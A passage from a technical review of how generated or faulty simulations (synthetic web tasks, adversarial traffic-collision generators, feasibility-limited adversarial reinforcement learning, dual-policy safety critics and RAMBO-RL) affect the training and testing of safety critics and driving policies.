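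Removing the check for a working route did more damage. The share of possible tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. Impossible tasks could explain part of that drop if the test sites also contained more of them. Even then, an equally skilled agent would have completed about 47% of the tasks, so this agent had probably learned less.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on three existing benchmarks that their generator did not produce. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

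| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Verified sites, reward at completion only | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Verified sites, full reward | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

Roughly half of the gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++ seems to come from verification, and the rest from the reward for progress. That split assumes that the agent in the first row was also rewarded only at completion, but the comparison doesn't include that detail. On WebArena, the 2.3-point difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error.

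Counting faults is a poor way to estimate how much harm they do. When Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into verified sites, the most common kind, invalid content, often had little effect. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms were rarer but reduced the agent's success the most. In a separate audit of 1,286 known faults, the verifier found 91.6% of those that made a task impossible, so some impossible tasks probably remained.

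### A failed task is not an accident

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent, not a safety critic, and their failure signal means only that the agent did not complete its task. Safety labels need a separate test for harm, because an agent can fail to buy the mouse without harming anyone, or complete the order but send the customer's card details to a stranger.

Simulator faults could corrupt that label too. Suppose a faulty site charges the customer twice whenever the agent presses "Place order", and the designers count a double charge as a safety failure. A critic trained on this site would give a high risk score to a correct action, and a safety filter using it could block purchases on sites that work properly.

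Searching for a working route would not reveal this fault, because the agent can always avoid a double charge by doing nothing. The scenario is therefore feasible in the sense used here, even though the site causes the double charge. A rule that rejects inconsistent updates, such as one that allows only one payment per order, could catch the fault.

Engineers can also blame the simulator too readily, dismissing inconvenient failures as faults and so removing real hazards from the critic's training data. Microsoft's *Echoverse* describes a system that uses graded runs of a computer-use agent to repair defects in the synthetic world, its tasks or its grading program, and turns the remaining failures into training data. In the technical report, Microsoft (2026) adds that a repair must never weaken a goal to raise the pass rate. A similar rule for safety critics would let engineers discard a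 failure only after they have identified a specific fault, repaired it and rerun the same agent without the failure recurring.

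## Generated traffic collisions

Engineers often create simulated collisions for self-driving cars by taking a recording of uneventful traffic and changing another vehicle's path until it hits the car under test. The map, the starting positions and most of the traffic are real, so generator artifacts enter mainly through the altered path. Even if the physics is right, the crash can be unrealistic because the other driver does something no real driver would do.

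Engineers test a planner (the software that chooses a car's path) by running it through such scenes and counting its crashes. They also use the scenes to train driving policies and to tune planners' settings. Two of the methods below contain a learned component that is close to a safety critic, though none of the methods was designed to train one.

### Direct optimisation and learned traffic priors

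AdvSim, a method from 2021, optimises the attacking vehicle's path directly. It chooses the attacker in advance and adjusts its acceleration over time until the tested car fails. A bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel, turns the accelerations into a path. The model prevents the attacker from sliding sideways or spinning on the spot, but it contains no information about how people drive. AdvSim also requires that the attacker would miss the tested car if that car kept to its recorded path, so the tested car has at least one way to avoid the collision.

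*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a method that instead searches for collisions inside a model of traffic. The model is a network trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It predicts the next six seconds of motion for every vehicle in the scene from the previous two. The network represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder converts all the lists into paths together, so that the vehicles react to one another. The network also estimates how probable each z is, given the map and the past motion. This distribution is the learned traffic prior, which STRIVE uses to keep the scenarios plausible.

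STRIVE generates collisions by changing the latent vectors, z, that a decoder turns into vehicle paths, instead of changing the paths directly. The decoder ends in a bicycle model, a simplified model of how a car moves, so even an improbable z gives a path that a car could drive.

### STRIVE's objective

The search minimises a sum of four penalties:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

The first penalty draws the other vehicles towards the tested car:

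L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ · dᵢₜ²

Here dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the tested car at time t. The weight δᵢₜ is exp(−dᵢₜ) divided by its sum over all vehicles and times, so nearly all the weight goes to the vehicle that comes closest. STRIVE therefore does not need to choose an attacker in advance.

The second penalty keeps the vehicles' behaviour probable:

L_prior = −(1/N) · Σᵢ γᵢ · log p(zᵢ), with γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

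N is the number of other vehicles. L_init keeps each z near the value that reproduces the recording, using the same weights γᵢ. L_coll penalizes the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area.

The weights γᵢ relax the prior for the attacker, so the plausibility constraint is weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash. If three vehicles are 2, 6 and 10 m from the tested car at one moment, their weights δ are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, so their weights γ are 0.018, 0.982 and 0.9997. The nearest vehicle receives less than 2% of the full penalty for improbable behaviour. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the prior because the recordings contain no collisions, and with a strong prior the attacker rarely hit anything.

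STRIVE can't compute gradients through the planner it attacks. It therefore also tunes a latent vector z for the tested car until the traffic model imitates the planner's path, then optimizes the attack against this imitation. For a rule-based planner, the imitated path was about 1.2 m from the real one. The attack caused collisions in 27.4% of the scenes, compared with 1.2% when the same scenes were unmodified.

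### Collisions that the car could have avoided

Some of these collisions are unavoidable, for example when several vehicles squeeze the car from all sides. STRIVE therefore runs a second search that keeps the other vehicles on their paths and looks for a probable path on which the tested car avoids the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. It found such a path in 86.8% of the collisions with the rule-based planner. It found one least often for collisions from behind, probably because the following driver is usually at fault.

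The second search uses the whole scene, including the attacker's future movements. The escape it finds may require swerving before the attacker has done anything suspicious, so the check shows that a safe path exists but not that a driver could have known to take it.

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a baseline modelled on AdvSim, in scenes where the tested car replayed its recording and both methods caused a collision. The baseline's attackers accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²) and hit non-drivable areas more often (16.5% against 10.8%). The escape search succeeded in 73.4% of the baseline's scenes and 83.5% of STRIVE's. The baseline's paths were also far less probable under the learned prior, but that measure favours STRIVE because it comes from STRIVE's own traffic model.

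### Four generators on the same scenes

A third group provides a more neutral comparison of AdvSim and STRIVE. In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran both methods on the same recorded scenes, along with Bayesian optimisation (a general search method) and their own scene editor. The editor is an agent that can change a vehicle's path, add a vehicle or block part of the road. It is rewarded for leaving the car fewer safe manoeuvres, but penalised if it leaves none or if a learned traffic model rates its edits as improbable. The results are averaged over two planners.

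| Measure | Bayesian optimisation | AdvSim | STRIVE | Scene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Distance from a human-like path | 9.81 | 3.44 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Velocity divergence | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Acceleration divergence | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Jerk divergence | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Traffic-rule violations | 8.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

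The two methods with a learned traffic prior score better on every plausibility measure and also cause more collisions, so the prior did not weaken the attack here. STRIVE's collision rate here is far below the 27.4% reported in its own paper. Liu and colleagues used different planners and recordings, and they skipped STRIVE's first step, which removes scenes unlikely to produce a collision.

The collision rate measures how well an attack works against a particular car. In *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a generator caused a crash in 92.6% of scenes when the tested car replayed a recording, but in 39.0% when a learned policy drove it. The rate also doesn't distinguish a crash that requires a careless driver from one that requires a driver who wants to crash.

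The distance measure compares each path with that of a planner trained to imitate human driving. If the distance is averaged over the whole path, a vehicle can drive normally for several seconds and then swerve into the tested car with only a small increase in the average.

To calculate the divergences, Liu and colleagues compared a histogram of all the velocities in the generated traffic with one for recorded traffic. A divergence of zero means the two histograms are identical. They did the same for acceleration and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These histograms contain no positions, so a vehicle that crosses the centre line into an oncoming car at a steady 10 m/s adds the same values to them as one that keeps its lane at that speed. A smooth path can therefore score perfectly even if no real driver would follow it.

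Counting rule violations catches vehicles that drive off the road but misses strange behaviour that is legal. It can also penalise realistic collisions, because real drivers sometimes cause crashes by breaking a rule. Likelihood under a learned prior comes closest to measuring whether a person would drive as the generated vehicle does, but a prior trained on uneventful traffic will also rate a real crash as improbable.

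A generator that improves on one measure can get worse on another. When Wang and colleagues added traffic rules to their generator, road departures fell from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the share of scenes that exceeded an acceleration limit rose from 58.8% to 89.8%. When they also added physical limits, that share fell to 13.0%, with almost no loss of attack success.

### Making crashes while the policy learns

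STRIVE needs six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles, which is too slow for a policy that trains on millions of runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, therefore replace the search with a choice among ready-made candidates. A motion-forecasting network proposes likely future paths for one opponent, and CAT gives path i the score

Pᵢ · Σⱼ Pⱼ · cᵢⱼ

Pᵢ is the network's probability for the path. The sum runs over the tested car's latest attempts at the same scene, and Pⱼ is the probability of attempt j under the policy that produced it. The term cᵢⱼ is αᵏ if the two paths collide at step k and zero if they never collide. α is 1 or slightly less, and when it is less than 1, earlier collisions count for more. The opponent follows the path with the highest score, the policy trains against it, and CAT chooses again the next time the scene comes up.

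The factor Pᵢ favours likely paths, but only among those that collide. A path that misses the car in every attempt scores zero, so if only one candidate hits the car, it is selected however improbable it is. Plausibility then depends on the forecasting network not generating absurd paths. Zhang and colleagues report that policies trained this way drove more safely in both replayed recordings and generated attacks.

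Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, object that CAT's opponents often drive straight at the tested car, make no attempt to avoid it and do not react to what it does. SEAL scores candidates for closeness and also for how much they make the car change its behaviour:

closeness = exp(−d/8)

disruption = 1 − exp(−D/8)

Here d is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and D is the distance between the car's positions in two successive runs, summed over all time steps. Passing within 2 m gives a closeness of 0.78 without any contact. A network predicts both scores in advance, so SEAL can select a near miss that forces the car to brake hard.

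Shortly before the expected moment of greatest risk, SEAL's opponent stops following the fixed path and reacts to the car using short learned manoeuvres, or skills. Stoler and colleagues extracted these skills from simulated vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, although they call the skills human-like. They took the adversarial skills from runs that ended in a crash. The opponent may therefore behave more like vehicles driven by that formula than like dangerous human drivers.

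Stoler and colleagues report that training with SEAL raised the policy's success rate by more than 20% over earlier methods. They tested the policy on attacks from several generators and on real recordings selected for high risk.

### Allowing only likely moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker more strictly. Its traffic model chooses a vehicle's next move from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate, much as a language model chooses the next word. Twice a second, SaFeR takes the 20 most likely moves and picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the tested car, avoiding moves after which a second network predicts an unavoidable collision. The feasible region is the set of states from which the car can still escape.

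Cui and colleagues varied the number of moves allowed. They measured collisions with a car that replays its recording, then had a reactive planner drive the same scenes to see how often it avoided a collision.

| Moves allowed | Collision rate | Planner escapes | Velocity divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
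| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Increasing the number of moves from 10 to 20 makes the attack nearly four times as effective, with little loss of realism by these measures. Going beyond 20 adds few collisions but triples the velocity divergence. With 20 moves but no feasible region, the collision rate rose to 82.7% and the planner escaped in only 52.7% of the scenes.

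The limit applies to each half-second separately, so a series of fairly likely moves can still produce a very unlikely path. If each move is a tenth as likely as the most likely one, after eight seconds (16 moves) the path is 10¹⁶ times less likely than one that always takes the most likely move. Ordinary drivers also depart from the most likely move, but not always toward the same car.

The network that defines the feasible region resembles a safety critic in that it estimates from the current state whether the car can still avoid a crash, much like LatentSafe's critic with the sign reversed. It learned from 300,000 simulated interactions, a third of them attacks by another generator, SAFE-SIM, so it could have learned SAFE-SIM's artifacts. The planner used to measure escapes also drove the tested car in some of the training data, which may make the escape rate look better than it would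 with an unfamiliar planner.

In the same comparison, FREA, an earlier generator that also uses feasibility, had a collision rate of 53.6% and an escape rate of 71.9%. Cui and colleagues did not train a driving policy on scenes from either generator, so these results apply only to testing.

### Starting from the moment of impact

Most of these methods push an existing vehicle towards the tested car, which leads to odd driving if that vehicle starts too far away. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, add a new vehicle and work backwards from the crash. Their method, COSTER, has four steps:

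1. A network trained on recorded traffic predicts, for each short stretch of lane, whether a vehicle would be there and how fast it would be moving.
2. COSTER picks the moment at which the predicted speeds around the tested car are most varied, because earlier research links such variation to crashes.
3. It places a vehicle in the nearby stretch most likely to contain one and slides it towards the tested car until they touch.
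4. A second network, trained to reconstruct recorded paths in reverse, generates the new vehicle's approach.

Working backwards guarantees that the attacker meets the tested car's recorded path, so no search is needed to steer it there. COSTER does not check whether the tested car could have avoided the collision. Kim and Choi acknowledge that COSTER may overlook hazards in steady traffic, where speeds vary little.

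Kim and Choi also ran CAT, SEAL and Adv-BMT, an earlier method that works backwards from a randomly placed collision. The attacker crossed the road boundary in 10.2% of COSTER's paths, compared with 12.3% of CAT's, 19.1% of SEAL's and 62.3% of Adv-BMT's, so COSTER's advantage over CAT was small. In their examples, CAT sometimes failed to cause a collision, and SEAL's attacker did not respond properly to the tested car. Kim and Choi chose those examples, and they were comparing these methods with their own.

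Adv-BMT had the lowest velocity divergence of the four methods but left the road most often, so a method can match a velocity histogram well and still generate very implausible paths. Adv-BMT's random starting positions seem to cause the off-road paths. When Kim and Choi gave Adv-BMT's network their own starting positions, the share of paths leaving the road fell to 19.4%. When they gave COSTER's network random ones, its share rose to 51.8%.

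### Do implausible crashes make a driver worse?

Kim and Choi provide the most direct comparison. They trained driving policies on 1,000 scenes from each method and tested them on two sets of scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real traffic recordings. One set contained 200 ordinary scenes. The other contained scenes that a scoring method called SafeShift ranks in the top fifth for risk, which are the closest thing here to real near misses.

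| Training scenes | Attackers leaving the road | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, high-risk scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified recordings | No attackers | 17% ± 1 | 32% ± 3 |
| CAT | 12.3% | 18% ± 1 | 33% ± 3 |
| SEAL | 19.1% | 16% ± 1 | 27% ± 2 |
| Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 20% ± 2 | 38% ± 4 |
| COSTER, one path per crash | 10.2% | 15% ± 3 | 24% ± 1 |
| COSTER, five paths per crash | 10.2% | 15% ± 1 | 22% ± 2 |

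The policy trained on the least plausible crashes did worse than the one trained without generated crashes, in both ordinary and high-risk traffic, as one would expect if implausible crashes do harm. However, the differences are only 3 and 6 points, and the ± ranges meet or nearly meet. The other methods also do not follow this pattern, since SEAL's attackers leave the road more often than CAT's, but SEAL's policy crashed less.

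Adv-BMT's crashes were also much less varied. The spread of impact points around the car was 30 degrees, compared with 71 to 86 for the other methods. Its policy may therefore have done worse because it was trained repeatedly on much the same collision. The two hybrid versions would not have separated these explanations, because random placement reduced both plausibility and variety.

CAT's result conflicts with the improvement Zhang and colleagues report. One possible reason is that Kim and Choi appear to have trained on a fixed set of scenes, while CAT is designed to produce new attacks as the policy improves.

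Generated crashes that pass a plausibility check can still make a planner worse in ordinary traffic. Rempe and colleagues tuned their rule-based planner on a mixture of ordinary scenes and STRIVE's collisions. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary traffic. They attribute the rise to using one group of settings for both kinds of scene, which made the planner too aggressive for ordinary driving. If they are right, the harm came from mixing rare and common situations, and more realistic attackers might not have prevented it.

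*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) shows a smaller side effect of tuning a planner on generated scenes. The scenes came from an adapted version of STRIVE's traffic model, whose attackers Chen and colleagues describe as overly aggressive. The tuned planner changed lanes more often. It crashed less in head-on scenes (39.4%, down from 43.4%) but slightly more in lane-change scenes (8.7%, up from 8.1%). Tuning on Chen and colleagues' own, more controlled scenes gave the same 8.7%, so the aggressive attackers probably did not cause the increase. They did not report results for ordinary traffic.

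### A risk estimator trained on STRIVE's crashes

Rempe and colleagues removed the harm to ordinary driving by giving the planner a second group of settings for dangerous situations. A learned classifier uses the last two seconds of traffic to choose between the two groups. The classifier is therefore a simple risk estimator, and they trained it on STRIVE's scenes.

With the classifier, the collision rate returned to 4.6% in ordinary traffic and was 54.3% in generated scenes. A version that was told when each generated crash would occur, and switched settings two seconds before it, did no better. Recognising generated danger more accurately than the classifier did would therefore have helped the planner little, if at all. Any false alarms from the classifier did not raise the collision rate in ordinary traffic.

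But the dangerous scenes in the test also came from STRIVE. A classifier that had learned the driving style of STRIVE's attackers, which are largely unconstrained by the traffic prior, would have done just as well. Testing on real near misses would show whether the classifier had learned the hazard or the style, but Rempe and colleagues did not do this.

Engineers could use SaFeR's settings to test the effect of plausibility more directly. Raising the number of allowed moves from 20 to 50 triples the velocity divergence but raises the collision rate by only 3 points and lowers the escape rate by 5. Engineers could train one critic on the scenes from each setting, then compare the critics' missed hazards and false alarms on the same real recordings. They would also need to match the variety of crashes between the two sets of scenes, and Cui and colleagues did not measure that variety.

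## Adversaries that can make failure unavoidable

Rempe and colleagues discard traffic collisions that the tested car could not have avoided, and Cui and colleagues steer the attacker away from them. Unavoidable failures do more harm when an adversary trains alongside the agent, because they can come to make up all of the agent's training. Pinto and colleagues introduced this set-up, called robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017. The adversary controls some part of the environment, such as the forces applied to a robot, and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent learns to do as well as it can under the worst conditions the adversary can create.

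If the adversary can create a condition that no policy survives, it will learn to do so. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains in simulation. The adversary could put an item out of reach or permanently block an important corridor. Engineers could forbid both, but in a complex simulator they are unlikely to think of every impossible condition in advance.

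*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving adversary that combines an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed. The car loses its grip on the road under every policy, so every policy has the same worst-case score. Training on that score doesn't favor good driving over bad, and the agent may not even learn to drive in fine weather.

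Like the unsurvivable shove in the first section, such runs raise a safety critic's scores without showing which action helps. They can also obscure the evidence from runs in which the action matters. Suppose a robot falls ten steps from now in 90% of runs, whatever it does. In the other 10%, bracing prevents the fall and walking on leads to it, also after ten steps. The robot's state looks the same in both kinds of run. With a discount of 0.9, a fall ten steps away scores 0.35, so the critic learns 0.31 for bracing and 0.35 for walking on. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block both. If the critic had trained only on runs in which the robot could avoid the fall, it would have learned 0 and 0.35. Including the unavoidable falls shrinks the difference between the two actions to a tenth of its size, and estimation error could easily hide what remains.

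A critic that can observe the condition, such as wind strength, could learn separate scores for the two kinds of run. But 90% of its data would still come from cases where the choice of action makes no difference.

### Allowing only solvable conditions

The method of Lanier and colleagues, FARR, limits the adversary to conditions in which some policy could do reasonably well. Let U(π, θ) be the average return (total reward) of policy π under condition θ. The λ-feasible set contains every condition in which the best policy earns at least λ:

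F(λ) = { θ : max over π of U(π, θ) ≥ λ }

Ideally, λ is the lowest return a perfect agent would earn across the conditions it will meet in use. For example, a hypothetical delivery drone trains in three kinds of weather, and its regret is the gap between the best achievable return and its current return.

| Weather | Best achievable return | Current return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90 | 80 | 10 |
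| Gusts | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Hurricane | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An unrestricted adversary picks the hurricane, where the drone's return is lowest and no training can raise it. With λ set to 50, the hurricane is not feasible, so FARR picks gusts. An adversary that maximises regret also picks gusts, because the drone's return can improve most there.

The two methods choose different conditions once the drone has learned to fly in gusts as well as any policy can. Its return there is now 60, which is still the lowest in the feasible set, so FARR keeps choosing gusts. Regret in gusts has fallen to zero, so the regret adversary switches to calm weather. Maximising regret suits an agent that should improve wherever it can, while FARR suits one that must not do badly in any feasible condition. FARR also depends on the threshold λ. Setting it to 70 would exclude gusts, and setting it to 5 would include the hurricane.

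FARR gives the adversary a penalty C whenever it picks an infeasible condition, so nobody has to list the feasible conditions beforehand. If C is larger than any return the agent could get, an infeasible choice is always worse for the adversary than a feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that a solution of this game is also a solution of the game with only feasible conditions. The extra computation goes into estimating the best achievable return, for which FARR trains a separate policy on every condition it considers.

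### A robot that jumps into lava

Lanier and colleagues compared FARR with an unrestricted adversary, a regret adversary and domain randomisation, which draws conditions at random. They scored each agent by its average return in the worst feasible condition.

In their simplest test, an agent searches for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it enters the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ at −10, goals in the lava are infeasible.

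The unrestricted adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump straight in. This was the best response because searching the platform for 20 steps would have given a lower return. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour because most of the possible goals were in the lava. The regret adversary chose mostly platform goals, but not the hardest mixture of them, so its agent also had a lower worst-case return than FARR's agent, which had the best.

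Impossible training conditions made the lava agent reckless. It treated failure as certain and chose the quickest way to fail. A safety filter that has to fall back on the lowest-scoring of several dangerous actions could make a similar mistake. People usually expect impossible conditions to make an agent too cautious instead, like the robot in Lanier and colleagues' example, which stops trying to fetch a bowl because the adversary keeps hiding it in a locked cabinet.

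The other tests used three simulated walking or running robots. The adversary set two parameters that determined the distribution of horizontal pushes on the robot's body. Lanier and colleagues tried three values of the threshold λ for each robot. The unrestricted adversary consistently chose pushes outside every feasible set, and the agents trained against it failed to learn. Agents trained with FARR did well for every robot and threshold, while domain randomisation and regret worked only for some.

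To grade these tests, Lanier and colleagues determined which conditions were feasible by dividing the two parameters into a grid of 121 combinations and training seven policies on each. That would be impractical with many parameters. FARR itself looks for new conditions by random search, which they list as a limitation. They also measured only the agents' returns, so the benefit for a critic is an inference.

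### Learning which conditions are solvable

Feasibility-guided exploration, a method from So and colleagues, jointly learns a single policy for different conditions and an estimate of which conditions are feasible. A condition can include the starting state, the physics and the definition of failure. It is feasible if some policy can stay safe from start to finish.

The labels for this estimate are one-sided. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible. A failed run proves nothing, because a better policy might have succeeded. The method therefore keeps a store of every condition that the agent has ever survived, and trains a classifier on a mixture of that store and the latest runs. For a condition θ, the ideal output is

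q(θ) = [α · D(θ) + (1 − α) · p(θ) · R(θ)] / [α · D(θ) + (1 − α) · R(θ)]

D(θ) is how common the condition is in the store, R(θ) is how common it is in the latest runs, and p(θ) is the chance that the current policy survives it. The mixing weight α was 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the agent once survived a condition but now always fails in it, and the condition is equally common in both sources. Then q is 0.5, which just meets the method's cut-off for "feasible". Without the store, q would be zero, and the classifier would label a solvable condition infeasible.

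An impossible condition never enters the store and always ends in failure, so the classifier's ideal output for it is zero. But the ideal output is also zero for a solvable condition that the agent has not yet solved. A rating of "infeasible" therefore means only that the agent has not solved the condition so far, and the method keeps returning to these conditions. In the experiments, 88% of new runs started from conditions the classifier currently rated infeasible. Another 10% started from conditions the agent had solved but had since done badly in, and 2% came from the original distribution.

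So and colleagues compared this method with eight others, including FARR, the regret method PAIRED and a version of robust adversarial reinforcement learning. On difficult conditions in tasks that used the MuJoCo physics simulator, they report over 50% more coverage (the share of feasible conditions in which the agent stays safe) than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot could fall through a small gap between two platforms. The agent first learned to stay safe on the flat parts. After that, a third of the runs started near the gap until the agent had learned to stay safe there too.

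The size of the advantage depends partly on how the researchers defined "feasible". They could not compute the true feasible set, so they counted a condition as feasible if any method had solved it. In most tasks, feasibility-guided exploration solved nearly all the conditions that only one method solved. The score excluded conditions that no method solved, so coverage close to 100% does not mean that the agent solved nearly everything solvable. The comparison between methods is still informative, because each extra condition is one in which the agent stayed safe in the simulator.

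The unrestricted adversary did better here than expected from the lava test, finding the second-largest number of new difficult conditions in three of five tasks. But it also lost the most conditions that domain randomisation could handle. So and colleagues attribute this loss to unstable training.

Estimates of regret can also be wrong. PAIRED estimates the best achievable return by training a second agent. On a hard but solvable condition, both agents fail at first, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that condition. FARR has a related weakness, since the separate policy it trains on a condition may fail to learn a solution that exists. Both methods can miss an avoidable hazard because it is hard to learn to avoid.

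When outcomes are partly random, a single safe run doesn't prove that a scenario is solvable, as So and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a car skids off an icy bend 99 times in 100 whatever the driver does. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is more than 99%, and that escape would permanently mark the bend as solvable. A simulator fault that lets the car pass through a barrier would have the same effect.

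### A second policy that looks for trouble

In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the adversary no control over the environment. They train a second policy that drives the same robot in the same surroundings and tries to break the safety rules. This policy cannot create a snowstorm, for example, because it can only do things that the robot itself could do.

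The method trains a safety critic in the strict sense, with the same recursive target that Srinivasan and colleagues use. It addresses a problem that Ju and colleagues also met. A safer policy produces fewer failures for the critic to learn from, so the critic becomes less accurate, and the policy that relies on it then becomes less safe. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox.

They support this with a bound on the critic's relative error, which grows with the variance of the number of steps before a failure. A random walk shows why. Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a cliff and moves one step towards it with probability p, or one step away otherwise. If p is 0.9, it takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the cliff, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. If p is 0.6, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation about 35. (The paper's own formula for this example uses the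 square of the distance where it should use the distance, but the variance rises either way.)

In this example, the error rises along with the bound, although a rising bound does not guarantee this. With 100 sampled walks and a discount of 0.97, the typical error in the estimated score is about 0.8% for the reckless robot and 6% for the more careful one.

The proof applies only to policies that are at least as likely to move towards failure as away from it. It also assumes that every sampled run eventually ends in failure, so it doesn't account for the shortage of failures when a policy is nearly safe. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the paradox than the theorem.

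In the experiments, the second policy becomes active when the critic rates more than 95% of recent samples as safe. It then collects half of the new data, so the total amount does not change. Two measures keep its failures from distorting the critic:

- A limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities of two policies differ, keeps the second policy close to the first.
- Importance weights reduce the influence of behaviour that the first policy would rarely show. If the second policy chooses an action with probability 0.4 and the first would choose it with probability 0.2, the sample counts half as much.

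The weights multiply along a run, so ten such actions in a row reduce the weight to about a thousandth. Keeping the two policies close is meant to stop the weights from shrinking to almost zero, as they would for the truck crashes found by adaptive stress testing. However, the main experiments set the limit at 5 per step, which would permit an average log-weight of −5 per step, a factor of about 0.007. Yang and colleagues do not report how large the weights were.

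### What the extra violations changed

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety rules. In most of them, the second policy raised the share of rule-breaking samples about tenfold, from below 1%. In four tasks, they also compared the critic's scores with what happened. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were more spread out without it.

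The table compares the method with and without the second policy on four tasks. Violations are the average number of rule-breaking steps per episode near the end of training.

| Task | Violations without | Violations with | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
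| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

In PointGoal, where a small robot has to reach a goal while avoiding marked hazards, violations fell by 85% with little loss of return. The PointPush result is less certain, because the five training runs varied by more than the difference between the averages. A simpler method that subtracts a penalty for each violation had slightly fewer violations there (0.38). Across all 14 tasks, the method with the second policy had the fewest violations and close to the highest return.

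Loosening the KL limit shows the effect of taking failures from behaviour too unlike the agent's own. Both measures are relative to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which would score 1 on each.

| KL limit | Violations, eight tasks | Return, eight tasks | Violations, CarPush | Return, CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.890 | 0.010 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.938 | 0.016 | 0.934 |
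| 10 | 0.060 | 0.833 | 0.387 | 0.021 |

Most of the increase at a limit of 10 comes from CarPush, where violations rose 24-fold and the robot almost stopped earning reward. CarPush violations also rose, from 0.016 to 0.150, when the second policy was used more often, becoming active at 50% safe samples instead of 95%. Yang and colleagues suspect that in both cases the two policies' data had become too different. So more synthetic failures improved the critic only while they stayed close to the agent's own behaviour and did not crowd out the rest of the data.

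The training has to take place in a simulator because searching for accidents with a real robot would be too dangerous. The critic was tested in the same simulator, so its better accuracy is not evidence that the simulated physics is correct.

### A world model that turns against the agent

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the world model itself as the adversary. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed set of recordings. An agent trained in an ordinary world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by driving into a wall that the model lets it pass through. RAMBO changes the model so that its mistakes hurt the agent instead.

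Training alternates between the two sides. The agent improves its policy inside the model, and the model then changes its predictions to reduce

L = c · V − average of log T(s′, r | s, a)

V is the agent's expected return in the model. T is the probability that the model assigns to the next state and reward, and the average is over the recorded transitions. The first term makes the model's predictions worse for the agent, and the second keeps them consistent with the recordings. The weight c was 0.0003 in most settings, so the recordings largely determine the predictions wherever there are enough of them.

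A simplified calculation shows how the balance depends on the data. Suppose the model makes a separate Gaussian prediction for each region, with standard deviation σ, and that shifting a prediction by d lowers V by g · d. If the region supplies a share w of the recordings, the likelihood term rises by w · d² / (2σ²). The shift that minimises L is then

d = c · g · σ² / w

A region with a ten-thousandth of the recordings therefore gets a shift 1,000 times as large as a region with a tenth of them. Where there are no recordings, nothing limits the shift. But the agent's imagined runs start from recorded states and last only two or five steps, so they cannot go far from the data.

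Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard set of recordings from simulated robots. Its total score on 12 walking and running datasets was 826, compared with 773 for the best earlier method and 694 for RAMBO without the adversarial changes. The 826 is a little inflated because the researchers ran three settings on each dataset and reported the best. One setting, c = 0, switches the adversary off, and it worked best on some datasets. When they chose the setting without looking at test scores, the total was 785.

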